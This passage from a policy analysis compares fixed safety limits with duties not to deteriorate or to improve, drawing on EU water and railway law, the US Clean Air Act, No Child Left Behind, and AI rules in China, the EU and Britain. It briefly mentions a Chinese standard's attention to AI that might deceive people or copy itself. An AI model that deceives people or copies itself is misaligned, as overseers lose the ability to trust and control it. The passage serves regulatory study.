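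The exemption limits what claimants can achieve. A government may approve a harmful project if it has taken all practicable steps to reduce the damage, has explained its reasons in the river's management plan, and has no significantly better environmental option that is feasible at a proportionate cost. The project must also serve an overriding public interest or bring benefits that outweigh the damage. In *Commission v Austria* (2016), the European Commission sued over a hydropower plant on the river Schwarze Sulm, and the Court dismissed the action because it accepted that Austria could rely on the exemption. A no-deterioration duty that is easy to breach can therefore still allow much deterioration if governments can easily justify it.

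### How the railway test works

EU railway law also forbids deterioration, but relies on a statistical test instead of a court case. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method on Common Safety Targets*, the aim is to ensure that safety performance does not decrease in any member state. National safety authorities collect accident data from railway companies, and the Agency uses them to assess each country every year.

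The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) sets out a method that adds deaths and serious injuries, counting ten serious injuries as one death, and divides the total by the distance trains travel. Each country has a *national reference value* for each group of people at risk, such as passengers, staff and users of level crossings. The current values come from accidents between 2004 and 2009. The Commission calls the reference value the "maximum tolerable level" of risk, so in form it is a fixed limit. But each country's limit is based on its own past performance, which makes it a no-deterioration duty with a fixed baseline.

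The EU also has a *common safety target*, which is the lower of the highest national reference value and ten times the European average. If a country's reference value is above the target, the target becomes its limit. This has never happened, because no country's reference value exceeds ten times the average. Countries with dangerous railways therefore only have to match their own past safety record.

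A single accident can greatly change a small country's figures, so the method uses a weighted average of the five most recent years. Each year's weight depends on how far its result $x_i$ lies from the ordinary average $\bar{x}$:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\max(|x_i-\bar{x}|,\; 0.01\,\bar{x})} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted average} = \frac{\sum w_i x_i}{\sum w_i}$$

The weighted average changes little after one bad year but sharply after two. Suppose a country's results are 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 16. The ordinary average is 6, but the weighted average is only about 4.6, because 16 is far from the other results and gets little weight. If the next year's result is also 16, the first year drops out of the calculation and the weighted average rises to about 7.7.

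The assessment has four steps. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) applies all four to Slovakia's figures for railway staff. These figures are weighted deaths per billion train-kilometres, and Slovakia's reference value is 2.71.

| Step | Test | Slovakia's staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latest year or the weighted average is no higher than the reference value | 43.21 in 2021; weighted average 19.78 | Fails |
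| 2 | The weighted average is no more than 20% above the reference value, if necessary after removing one exceptionally severe accident | Ceiling 3.25; no accident qualified for removal | Fails |
| 3 | The country has not failed step 2 before in the last three years | It also failed in the previous year's assessment | Fails |
| 4 | Accidents per train-kilometre show no statistically significant increase | No significant increase | Passes |

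The Agency classified this as a "possible deterioration of safety performance". The more serious finding, "probable deterioration", appears to require failure at both of the last two steps. Step 4 allows for chance. For example, if a country expects 20 accidents a year, a rise to 25 would not be significant.

Slovakia's 2021 figure for staff was about 16 times the reference value, but this may represent very few people. On a network where trains travel 50 million kilometres a year, the reference value of 2.71 corresponds to little more than one serious injury a year, and Slovakia's figure of 43.21 to about two deaths. The Agency acknowledges that its method produces more negative results where casualties are rare.

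### When the railway test lets a country pass

A country passes at the first step if either its latest year or its weighted average is good enough. Sweden passed in the 2023 assessment because it recorded no deaths or serious injuries among its railway staff in 2021, although its weighted average of 9.32 was more than three times its reference value of 2.86. The two previous assessments had found a possible deterioration in the same category.

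Romania passed in a different way. Its staff figure for 2021 was 40.07, against a reference value of 22.30, but its weighted average of 23.87 was within the 20% tolerance. Using an average and a tolerance seems reasonable for a noisy measure, but if a country can fail only after several bad years, staff or passengers bear the risk in the meantime.

The frozen baseline is a bigger weakness, because railways have become much safer since 2009 and most countries are now far below their reference values. Poland's reference value for passengers is 116.13 and its recent weighted average is 7.72, so its passenger risk could rise to 15 times that average before reaching the reference value. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022) repeated the Agency's 2020 assessment with reference values from 2013 to 2017. Failures at the second step rose from 11 to 31, and only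 three cases failed under both sets of values.

Updating the reference values would make the test more sensitive but would also create a ratchet effect. The Agency still recommends an update. It points out that the old values came from a different source, which assigned some accidents to different groups of people. This particularly affects the category "others", which produced four of the five negative results in 2023, so some of the apparent deterioration may come from the change of data. The Agency was still using the old values in its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025), and it lists them as a known weakness on its page for the 2026 assessment.

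The test is even less suitable for catastrophes. On 28 February 2023, two trains collided at Tempi in central Greece, killing 57 people. The Agency's 2023 assessment, published that March, used data up to 2021 and found Greece's performance acceptable in every category. Later assessments may not count such an accident in full, because the second step removes a country's worst recent accident if it was more severe than any in the baseline period. This makes sense for detecting a gradual trend, since a single accident is weak evidence of a trend. An AI standard that copied this step would disregard the kind of event that regulators most want to prevent.

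### What follows from "possible" and "probable"

A country with a possible deterioration must send the European Commission a report explaining the likely causes. If the finding is probable deterioration, the country must also include a safety enhancement plan if appropriate. The method provides for no fines, and the European Union Agency for Railways says there are no further enforcement actions. No country appears to have been sanctioned for a deterioration.

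Even the reporting duty has had limited effect. Between 2010 and 2020 the Agency recorded 74 possible or probable deteriorations. Because one report can cover several categories, countries should have sent 31 reports from 2014 to 2019, but the Agency could find only 17. It concluded that some of the missing reports were probably never written and that nobody had followed them up. It says the whole system suffers from "poor application and enforcement".

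The Agency did find some benefits. In most countries these are the only numerical targets for railway safety, and officials said the results had sometimes helped persuade governments to invest. European railways also became safer throughout the period, but the evaluation can't show that the targets were the cause. Most officials who answered its questionnaire were neutral on whether the assessments had contributed to national safety measures.

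### What made a directional duty provable

The water and railway duties both forbid deterioration, so the kind of criterion can't explain why one stopped a major project and the other led to 17 reports. The main difference is what an outsider can do with a finding.

| Duty | Starting point | Who measures | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide limit | None needed | National authorities, by EU rules | Court orders for a plan; in France, financial penalties |
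| Exposure target of 2008 | Average around 2010 | National authorities, by EU rules | Uncertain, because governments can plead disproportionate cost |
| No deterioration of water | Existing class of each element | National authorities, with upper grades aligned across countries | Refusal of the project, unless it is exempt |
| No deterioration of railway safety | Average from 2004 to 2009 | EU agency, from national data | A report to the Commission, sometimes with a plan |

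The right to sue seems to have mattered more than the precision of the test. A fixed starting point and defined classes did help BUND, by turning a general argument about the health of a river into a question that a judge could answer. The railway method has the equivalent in its reference values and 20% tolerance, but it gives passengers or unions no role, so enforcement depends on whether the Commission pursues a government that doesn't reply.

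An independent measurer appears less essential in these cases than one might expect. ClientEarth proved its case with data from the British government's own monitors, and the German authority had itself predicted that the Weser would get worse. EU rules on how to measure, together with publication, allowed the defendants' data to be used against them. AI developers are not subject to the same rules on measurement and publication, and Volkswagen's emissions software showed how a company can control a test result, so an outside measurer is probably necessary for developers.

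Applied to AI, the Weser test would stop a developer with five safety measures from reporting only the one that happened to improve, because a fall of one grade on any of them would be a breach. But a developer could then be found in breach by chance. Suppose a grade ends at 10 harmful answers per million conversations, the true rate is 9.5 on each of the five measures, and reviewers check a million conversations for each. They would find more than 10 harmful answers on any one measure about 35% of the time, and would wrongly find at least one breach across the five about 89% of the time.

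The railway method can reduce such errors. If the rule tolerated 20% above the boundary and required the same subject to fail two reviews in a row, the chance of a false finding would drop to about 13%. However, the test would also miss more real increases. If the true rate on one subject rose to 15, the two reviews would detect it only about 54% of the time. Reviewing more conversations would reduce both kinds of error, so a regulator who wants a fair and enforceable duty needs larger samples.

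### A comparison within one law

A good comparison of fixed and directional duties would hold the courts, the measurements and the claimants constant. The Water Framework Directive comes close, because it requires water bodies to reach good status by a deadline and also forbids letting any element of their status deteriorate. Researchers could use the monitoring data to list every water body that missed good status and every element that fell by a class. They could then follow a random sample of each for six years, the interval at which governments review their plans.

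For each case, researchers would record whether anyone proved a breach, how long that took, what the evidence cost and whether the water recovered. If claimants proved and reversed deterioration about as often as failures to reach the standard, the directional duty would be no weaker in practice. Counting only court judgments would be misleading, since organisations such as BUND tend to bring cases they expect to win. Researchers would also have to separate breaches from exempt projects, and compare the waters in court cases with similar waters that nobody sued over, because some would have recovered without a lawsuit.

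The new air directive will allow a second comparison after 2030, between its stricter limits and its binding duty to reduce average exposure. Both comparisons would concern governments' duties over rivers and air, which can't be withdrawn or replaced as an AI model can. To find out whether the same features are enough for AI, a regulator would have to impose both kinds of duty on developers and require them to keep old models available, so that outsiders could still test the baseline after a product changed.

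## Two American laws that set both a limit and a rate of improvement

Proving a breach in court doesn't necessarily make air cleaner or products safer. Two American laws offer evidence on results because each applied both a fixed limit and a required rate of improvement to the same areas or schools. Under the Clean Air Act, an area with too much ozone must cut its emissions by a stated percentage and bring its air within the limit by a deadline. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a school could pass by meeting either the fixed limit or the required rate of improvement.

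### The air limits and the progress rule

The EPA sets national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Each year it classifies every county as in "attainment" or "nonattainment" for each pollutant. Nonattainment counties face stricter rules. For example, a factory that wants to add capacity there must install the technology with the lowest achievable emissions, whatever it costs. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites an estimate that the resulting productivity loss costs manufacturers about $20 billion in revenue a year.

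Congress also requires "reasonable further progress" towards the limits, but the law set no rate for this until 1990. The earlier wording, recorded in a note in the U.S. Code, required yearly cuts sufficient "in the judgment of the Administrator" to meet the limit on time.

In 1990 Congress added numbers for ozone. Ozone forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, which evaporate from fuels and solvents. The U.S. Code required states to cut emissions of these compounds by at least 15% within six years in areas with moderate or worse ozone pollution. In areas classed as serious or worse, states then had to cut a further 3% of the 1990 baseline each year, averaged over three years, until the deadline for meeting the limit. After $T$ years, for $T$ of 6 or more, the permitted emissions were

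$$E_T \le E_0\,[\,1 - 0.15 - 0.03\,(T-6)\,]$$

so an area with 15 years to meet the limit had to cut its emissions by 42%. Because every cut is a percentage of the same baseline, the rule creates no ratchet effect.

The rule also accounts for growth. If an area emitted 1,000 tons a day in 1990 and economic growth would have raised this to 1,100 by 1996, the state had to cut 250 tons to reach 850. A target for emissions per dollar of output, like the American climate target of 2002, would have let the total rise. States also get no credit for reductions from certain federal rules on car exhaust and petrol that predate the 1990 amendments, so they can't count some of the improvements that would have happened anyway. Regulators have to revisit these details whenever the limit changes. EPA's *Response to Comments* (2015), on the ozone limit adopted in 2008, has separate sections on the baseline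 year and on how to calculate reductions that earn no credit.

The limit applies to ozone in the air, which monitors record, while the progress rule applies to emissions, which states estimate from inventories of vehicles, factories and other sources. A state could make the 15% cut and see little change in ozone, because in some places ozone depends mainly on nitrogen oxides.

### The penalties for missing each

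According to Congressional Research Service (1997), a state faces the loss of federal money if it fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry out the measures in it, and doesn't correct the problem within 18 months. Having air that is too dirty isn't enough by itself. The plan includes the percentage cuts for ozone.

| Failure | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| The state has no acceptable plan, or doesn't carry it out | New plants must offset their emissions two for one; six months later, the state loses some federal highway funds |
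| An area misses the limit by its deadline | The state must submit a revised plan within a year |
| An area with severe ozone pollution misses the limit | Large polluters also pay fees, and the percentage cuts continue until the area meets the limit |

Under the two-for-one rule, a company that wants to open a plant emitting 100 tons a year must first secure cuts of 200 tons elsewhere. The fees in severe areas apply to whatever a large polluter emits above 80% of its baseline. They started at $5,000 a ton and are adjusted for inflation. A plant that still emits its baseline of 1,000 tons a year would pay for 200 tons, or $1 million a year at the original rate. It would pay nothing once it had cut its emissions by a fifth.

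A state that misses the limit thus mostly faces further duties to improve. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions for Ozone Nonattainment Areas* requires a state with a severe area that misses its deadline to demonstrate the percentage cut again in every three-year interval until the air meets the limit. This arrangement seems sensible because the limit determines when the duty ends, and the progress rule gives officials something to enforce in the meantime.

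### Whether nonattainment status cleaned the air

Greenstone (2003), in *Did the Clean Air Act Cause the Remarkable Decline in Sulfur Dioxide*, found that the official classification of counties did not follow the sulfur dioxide limit. He therefore could not test the limit's effect by comparing counties just above it with counties just below it, a method that relies on the two groups being similar except in their legal status. Of 19 nonattainment counties he studied in 1990, only one had exceeded the limit the year before, and 12 had not exceeded it in the previous ten years. EPA staff told him that a state had to apply to have a county reclassified, which often required an expensive computer model of local pollution. They also said they were open to requests for lighter oversight of counties that already met the limit.

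Greenstone instead compared nonattainment counties with others, adjusting for earlier pollution, the local economy and each county's status on other pollutants. He did this for the 1978, 1984 and 1990 classifications, following pollution until two years after each. For the 1978 classifications, sulfur dioxide fell much more in nonattainment counties than elsewhere, but it had already been falling faster there. Once he adjusted for earlier pollution levels with a standard regression, most of the estimates showed small increases relative to other counties, none of them statistically significant.

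The clearest sign of an effect was a reduction of 7% to 11% by 1992 after the 1990 classification. When Greenstone instead matched counties with a similar estimated probability of nonattainment status, the reduction was about half as large and could have been due to chance. He concluded that the classification played a minor role in the fall in sulfur dioxide, which averaged 0.030 parts per million at the monitors operating in 1970 and 0.006 at those operating in 1992. The act as a whole may have achieved more, because it also regulated polluters in attainment counties.

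County averages can also hide an effect. Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009), in *Measuring the Effects of the Clean Air Act Amendments on Ambient PM10*, tracked PM10 (particles less than 10 micrometres across) at 1,912 individual monitors from 1990 to 2005. The yearly limit was 50 micrograms per cubic metre. Because a single monitor over the limit can put a whole county in nonattainment, they expected local officials to concentrate on the dirtiest places.

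Their results fit that expectation. Nonattainment status made no detectable difference at the average monitor. But where a monitor had exceeded the limit the year before, pollution fell by 7 to 9 micrograms, or 11% to 14%, in their preferred estimates. Monitors that had exceeded the separate daily limit recorded two or three fewer days above it the following year. The reductions were about as large in attainment counties. A monitor in these counties can be over the limit for a year because the EPA bases its decision on a three-year average. Auffhammer and colleagues infer that the threat of nonattainment status works as well as the status itself.

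Chance may also explain some of the fall. A monitor is more likely to exceed the limit in an unusually bad year, and the next year will then tend to be better without any action. This would produce similar falls in both kinds of county. It would also fit their finding that the reductions grew steadily with the pollution level instead of starting at the limit. Readings at a single monitor typically varied by about 3.6 micrograms over the period, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although the dirtiest monitors may have varied more. *The City-Level Effects of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe, 2011), a later study of California, again found no significant effect for counties, but a 6% reduction for cities.

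None of this research tests the 15% rule, which applies only to ozone. Auffhammer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nonattainment status reduced one measure of summer ozone by 8% between 1977 and 1987, with weak or no effects on three other measures. But that was before Congress set the required percentage cuts. Since 1990, areas with moderate or worse ozone pollution have had to both meet the limit and make the cuts, so comparing them with cleaner areas would measure the combined effect of the two requirements.

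One boundary in the act could help to separate the two. Areas in the mildest class, "marginal", exceed the limit but don't have to make the 15% cut, while areas in the next class, "moderate", do. Researchers could compare areas on either side of that boundary, all of which exceed the limit. The comparison would be imperfect because moderate areas also have other duties, such as stricter controls on existing factories.

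### Cleaner air on monitored days

A pollution limit can also improve monitor readings more than it improves the air. To save money, many American particle monitors run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the schedule a year ahead, so polluters can find out which days will be measured. Resources for the Future's *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* reports that in 2015, 56% of monitors for fine particles collected data on fewer than 121 days.

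Zou used satellite measurements to check pollution on the days when the monitors weren't running. Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so this gap is hard to explain except as a response to the schedule. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day monitor closed.

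The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of exceeding the yearly limit of 15 micrograms. It was over 7% if the previous month's fine-particle level had been above that value, and there was no gap if pollution had been far below it. Local governments seem to have contributed, since on monitored days they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

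If a county had 15.8 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7% less, or 14.7, on monitored ones, its official average would be 14.7, within the limit, while its true average would be 15.6. This example exaggerates the likely error, because the large gaps occurred only after bad months, but it shows how a small response can make a county near the limit appear to comply. Pollution did fall on monitored days, and Zou found little sign that polluters shifted it to other days, so people got some benefit, but only on one day in six.

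Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity. It costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for the six-day schedule, and Zou puts the total saving from intermittent monitoring at about $12 million a year. Cleaner air on monitored days would not help a state meet the ozone progress rule, which uses emissions inventories, but a state that underestimated its emissions could appear to comply without making the required reductions.

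### The demand for 100% proficiency

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required each state to have every pupil "proficient" in reading and mathematics by the 2013–14 school year. Each state chose its own tests and pass marks, then set a target for the percentage of pupils who had to pass. The target rose in equal steps from a 2001–02 starting point to 100%.

A school that met the year's target made "adequate yearly progress". The Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* traces the idea to 1994. The school as a whole had to meet the target, and so did each large enough group of pupils within it. These groups included poor pupils, disabled pupils, pupils still learning English, and the main racial and ethnic groups. At least 95% of each group had to take the test, so a school couldn't pass by keeping weak pupils from taking it.

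If a group missed the target, the school could still pass under a provision called *safe harbor*. To qualify, the group had to reduce its share of non-proficient pupils by 10% from the previous year and improve on another indicator, such as the graduation rate. A school that received federal funds for poor pupils and failed two years in a row had to write an improvement plan and let its pupils transfer. Further failures could lead to restructuring.

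Under safe harbor, a school could meet either the limit or the required improvement, whereas an area with serious ozone pollution has to meet both. The difference matters for a hypothetical school that tests 200 pupils a year, of whom 60, or 30%, are proficient at the start. The state's target starts at 40% and rises by five percentage points a year. The school cuts its number of non-proficient pupils by exactly 10% every year.

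| School year | State target | Proficient pupils at the school | Pupils below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 40% (starting point) | 30% | 140 |
| 2002–03 | 45% | 37% | 126 |
| 2004–05 | 55% | 49% | 102 |
| 2007–08 | 70% | 63% | 74 |
| 2010–11 | 85% | 73% | 54 |
| 2013–14 | 100% | 80% | 40 |

The school passes every year despite missing the target, provided that its groups and other indicators improve too. In 2014 a fifth of its pupils are still below the pass mark. A higher-scoring school, with 85% of its pupils proficient in both 2013 and 2014, would fail in 2014 because it neither met the target nor improved.

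Education Week (2008) pointed out that a school relying on safe harbor could never reach 100% proficiency, because cutting the share of pupils who are not proficient by a tenth each year never brings it to zero. But it also doubted that the provision was easy to meet. A school where 90% of pupils were not proficient had to raise its pass rate by nine percentage points in a year, while a school where 10% were not proficient needed only one point. Schools with the lowest pass rates therefore had to make the largest gains, year after year.

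Chance also affected the results, especially for small groups. In a group of 40 pupils who each had a 70% chance of failing, the share below the pass mark would fall by a tenth or more about one year in four even if teaching stayed the same. A group whose true failure rate fell by exactly a tenth would meet the required improvement only about half the time. The law let states ignore very small groups and average up to three years of results. Both measures reduced these errors, but averaging delayed the response to a real change.

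### Higher scores, mostly in mathematics

No Child Left Behind covered every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected states for comparison. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, 2011) instead compared states that already had similar school accountability systems with states that did not. The federal law changed less in the first group, so a larger improvement in the second would suggest that the law had worked. The paper measured improvement with a national test that had no consequences for schools, which gave teachers little reason to prepare pupils for it.

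Dee and Jacob found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also found some gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among weaker pupils, but none in fourth-grade reading. These results are good evidence that the law changed outcomes, although states that already had accountability systems may have differed from the rest in other ways. They don't show whether the rising target or safe harbor was responsible, since schools in every state faced both.

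Not all pupils gained equally. *Left Behind by Design* (2010), by Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, compares Chicago fifth-graders who took the Illinois test in 2002, after the law had attached consequences to it, with fifth-graders who took it a year earlier and had similar third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle of the range scored higher than the earlier group. The weakest did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

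This is what one would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. If the mark is 200, raising one pupil from 195 to 201 helps the school, but raising another from 140 to 190 doesn't. Safe harbor had the same weakness because it counted pupils against the same mark, so replacing the limit with a required improvement would not have helped the weakest pupils. A measure that gave credit for every point gained might have helped them, whether the law set a limit on it or required it to rise.

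### Lower pass marks and the end of the limit

States could help their schools by making the tests easier to pass. The federal Education Department's National Center for Education Statistics checked for this by finding the score on the national test that corresponded to each state's pass mark. If 70% of a state's pupils passed the state test, for instance, the agency looked for the national test score that 70% of the state's pupils exceeded. It found that nearly a third of states had lowered their standard in at least one subject and grade between 2005 and 2007, while a smaller number had raised theirs.

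Lowering the pass mark helps a school against the state's target every year, but helps it through safe harbor only in the year of the change. Suppose a lower mark reduces the share of pupils who fail from 70% to 60% without any change in teaching. That 14% cut gets the school through safe harbor that year. The next year it starts from 60% and has to make a real improvement, unless the state lowers the mark again. The extra ten points still count toward the state's target. A criterion that measures improvement is therefore harder to satisfy with a single change of definition.

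As the target approached 100%, more schools missed it. In 2011 the education secretary, Arne Duncan, warned Congress that 82% of schools might fail that year. Education Week (2012), citing a study by the Center on Education Policy, reported that the actual figure for 2010–11 was nearly 50%. Even that was too many, because the sanctions were designed for exceptional cases. Almost any school that couldn't use safe harbor would have missed the final target.

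Congress had not revised the law, so from 2011 the Obama administration offered waivers, which more than 40 states received. A state could replace the 100% target with one of several alternatives, including a plan to halve the share of non-proficient pupils within six years. Safe harbor's 10% annual reductions would have cut that share by 47% over six years ($1 - 0.9^6$), so this alternative in effect made the old exception the main rule.

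The Every Student Succeeds Act, signed in December 2015, abolished the 100% deadline and the yearly progress test. States now set their own long-term goals. They must also identify certain schools for extra support, including at least the lowest-performing 5% of those that receive federal funds for poor pupils. Because this criterion is relative, some schools always qualify. But if every school got worse by the same amount, the rule would identify the same schools and no more.

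The 100% limit for American schools failed partly because no state knew how to meet it, and schools received waivers. The Clean Air Act's limits have lasted longer. Many areas have reached them, and others have received more time and further duties. An AI limit that every developer is bound to break would invite similar waivers. A regulator who wants a limit to last would do better to choose a level that some developers have already reached, or to decide in advance what happens to those that miss it.

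### The evidence a similar study of AI would need

Neither law assigned its criteria at random. The EPA applied the strictest rules to the most polluted areas, and No Child Left Behind applied the same rules to almost every public school. An AI regulator would probably also set the strictest requirements for the most capable models. Any difference in harm between models could then come from the models themselves as easily as from the rules.

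Researchers studying air and schools had plenty of measurements. Each county in Greenstone's study had a monitor with at least 6,570 hourly readings a year, and schools test most of their pupils annually. Even so, Greenstone couldn't firmly establish whether a reduction of about a tenth in 19 counties was real. AI catastrophes are far too rare for such a study, so researchers would have to use substitute measures to judge a rule meant to prevent them.

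## How AI laws and standards are written and enforced

The American laws on air quality and schools set a numerical target and specified who would measure it. Few AI rules do this, and most legislators have instead told developers to set their own limits and keep to them. The clearest exceptions are rules on chatbots' answers and car crashes, both of which occur often enough to be counted.

### China's pass rate for chatbots

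China has the most explicit fixed limit on what a chatbot may produce. Providers of generative AI must file with the provincial office of the internet regulator, in addition to an older filing for algorithms (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, says in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) that providers should submit a safety assessment when they file. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

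The standard requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion and promoting terrorism to gender discrimination and copyright infringement. An assessor measures this "qualified rate" using at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000. The test covers the model's output before any separate filter is applied. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a third set, which it ought to answer. Without the 5% limit, a model could score well by refusing almost everything.

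Test questions are designed to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean one ordinary conversation in ten goes wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a question like those in the test, a model that just passes gives 10 harmful answers per million conversations, the same as the hypothetical chatbot. If such questions became twice as common, the model would give 20 per million and still pass.

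An average over 31 risks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. The standard suggests at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks involving political, violent or discriminatory content. Fifty questions are 2.5% of a bank of 2,000, so a model that gave a harmful answer to every question about terrorism could still score about 97.5%. Under the Weser judgment, by contrast, a fall in a single element was enough for a breach.

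Providers that assess themselves have a further advantage because they build the question bank. The suggested minimum is 50 questions for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total, which leaves 870 for the provider to choose. If a model fails 15% of the first group and the provider fills the remaining places with easy questions, of which the model fails 2%, its overall failure rate is

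$$\frac{0.15 \times 1{,}130 + 0.02 \times 870}{2{,}000} \approx 9.3\%$$

and it passes. A regulator that used its own unpublished questions would remove this advantage.

The 2024 TC260 document sets numerical limits but gives providers some flexibility in meeting them. Providers can assess themselves if the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report. A provider that misses a requirement can describe its plan to meet it later, in which case the report's overall conclusion is that the provider "partially" meets the requirements. This option makes a fixed limit somewhat like a duty to improve, although the document doesn't specify whether the regulator will accept such a filing.

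The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept the 90% figure in its main text but moved the two refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". The 2024 document required providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. The State Administration for Market Regulation has dropped those limits, and each provider must now set its own rule and announce it. "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, though it is meant to support the compulsory filing process.

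None of these numbers covers catastrophic risk directly. The 2024 document told providers to "pay close attention" to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no test or limit for any of these.

### Enforcement in China

Providers had completed filings for 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that use a model somebody else has already filed. The notice doesn't include the number of providers that applied and failed, so the filing requirement could be a serious obstacle or a formality.

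The regulator also acts against products already online. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Their targets included unfiled models, weak filtering, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, but Xinhua gives no breakdown. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes all of them as "removed", although the Chinese wording could also cover milder measures.

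In the same month, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, with measures that included warnings and orders to make corrections, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). None of these reports mentions a model that scored below 90%. A likely reason is that inspectors can spot a missing label or filing number immediately, whereas proving a pass rate of 88% takes a thousand questions and agreement on how to grade the answers. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

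### Deaths per hour and the careful driver

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an "indicative" figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Aviation has the same rate as its overall objective for accidents caused by aircraft systems. The EU figure "could be considered", but manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and may use a different measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

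As with aircraft, a manufacturer can't confirm such a low rate by testing before a vehicle goes on sale. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driven 3,000 hours a year, would have to run for ten years without a death to show it with 95% confidence. Approval therefore depends on simulations, track tests, road tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a relative criterion without a number. It requires the government to write safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reckless. For example, if human drivers caused 10 deaths per billion kilometres on average and careful and competent ones caused 5, an automated vehicle that caused 7 would be safer than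 the average driver but would not meet the British criterion.

Accident statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so somebody has to estimate careful drivers' accident rate. The choice of data could decide whether a vehicle passes, and manufacturers will want a high estimate. The safety principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles, which requires estimating how safe the roads would be without them. The government will be able to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation and fine the company responsible. It planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so the standard has no enforcement record yet.

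### Computing power as a trigger

AI laws also contain numerical thresholds that, like capability thresholds, trigger further duties such as risk assessment and reporting but don't limit risk themselves. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California and New York use $10^{26}$ to define the models their laws cover.

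A compute threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today could be matched after $T$ years with

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^T}$$

operations. This falls below the European threshold after about 2.1 years. The European Commission can deal with this by changing the threshold or by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk. Compute remains useful for deciding whom to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but another rule has to determine how much risk is acceptable.

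### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also has a relative criterion. A developer can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of relevant capabilities. The new model must also have no known differences, for instance in its safeguards, that would be expected to increase the risk.

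The comparison with an earlier model determines how much evidence the developer must collect, but it doesn't replace the judgement that the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible use of a relative criterion, because if a company has thoroughly assessed one model and then releases a smaller version with lower scores, repeating every test would add little.

The code accepts as a reference model one that has completed the full risk assessment, which prevents a long chain of lightly tested models, each compared only with the one before. But it also accepts a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. Some of those older models never went through a comparable assessment, so this exception may let a developer compare a new model with one whose risks nobody has examined properly.

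### Continual improvement and what an auditor checks

The best-known requirement to improve in AI standards is in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An organisation that wants a certificate must "continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of its management system. The standard sets no rate or deadline for this improvement. The management system consists of the organisation's policies and procedures, so the AI product itself doesn't have to become safer.

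An auditor therefore looks mainly at records. The organisation must show that it has criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risks, assesses its risks, carries out internal audits, reviews the results with senior management and corrects the faults it finds. Its objectives must be measurable "if practicable". Certificates usually last three years, with yearly visits in between, and an organisation that doesn't fix a serious fault can lose its certificate.

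A developer can keep its management-system certificate even if its chatbot starts giving more harmful answers, as long as it records the increase and plans a correction. It risks losing the certificate if it has held no management review and kept no records, even if harmful answers have fallen from 10 per million conversations to 6. A good management system may well make products safer over time, but the certificate isn't evidence that they have become safer.

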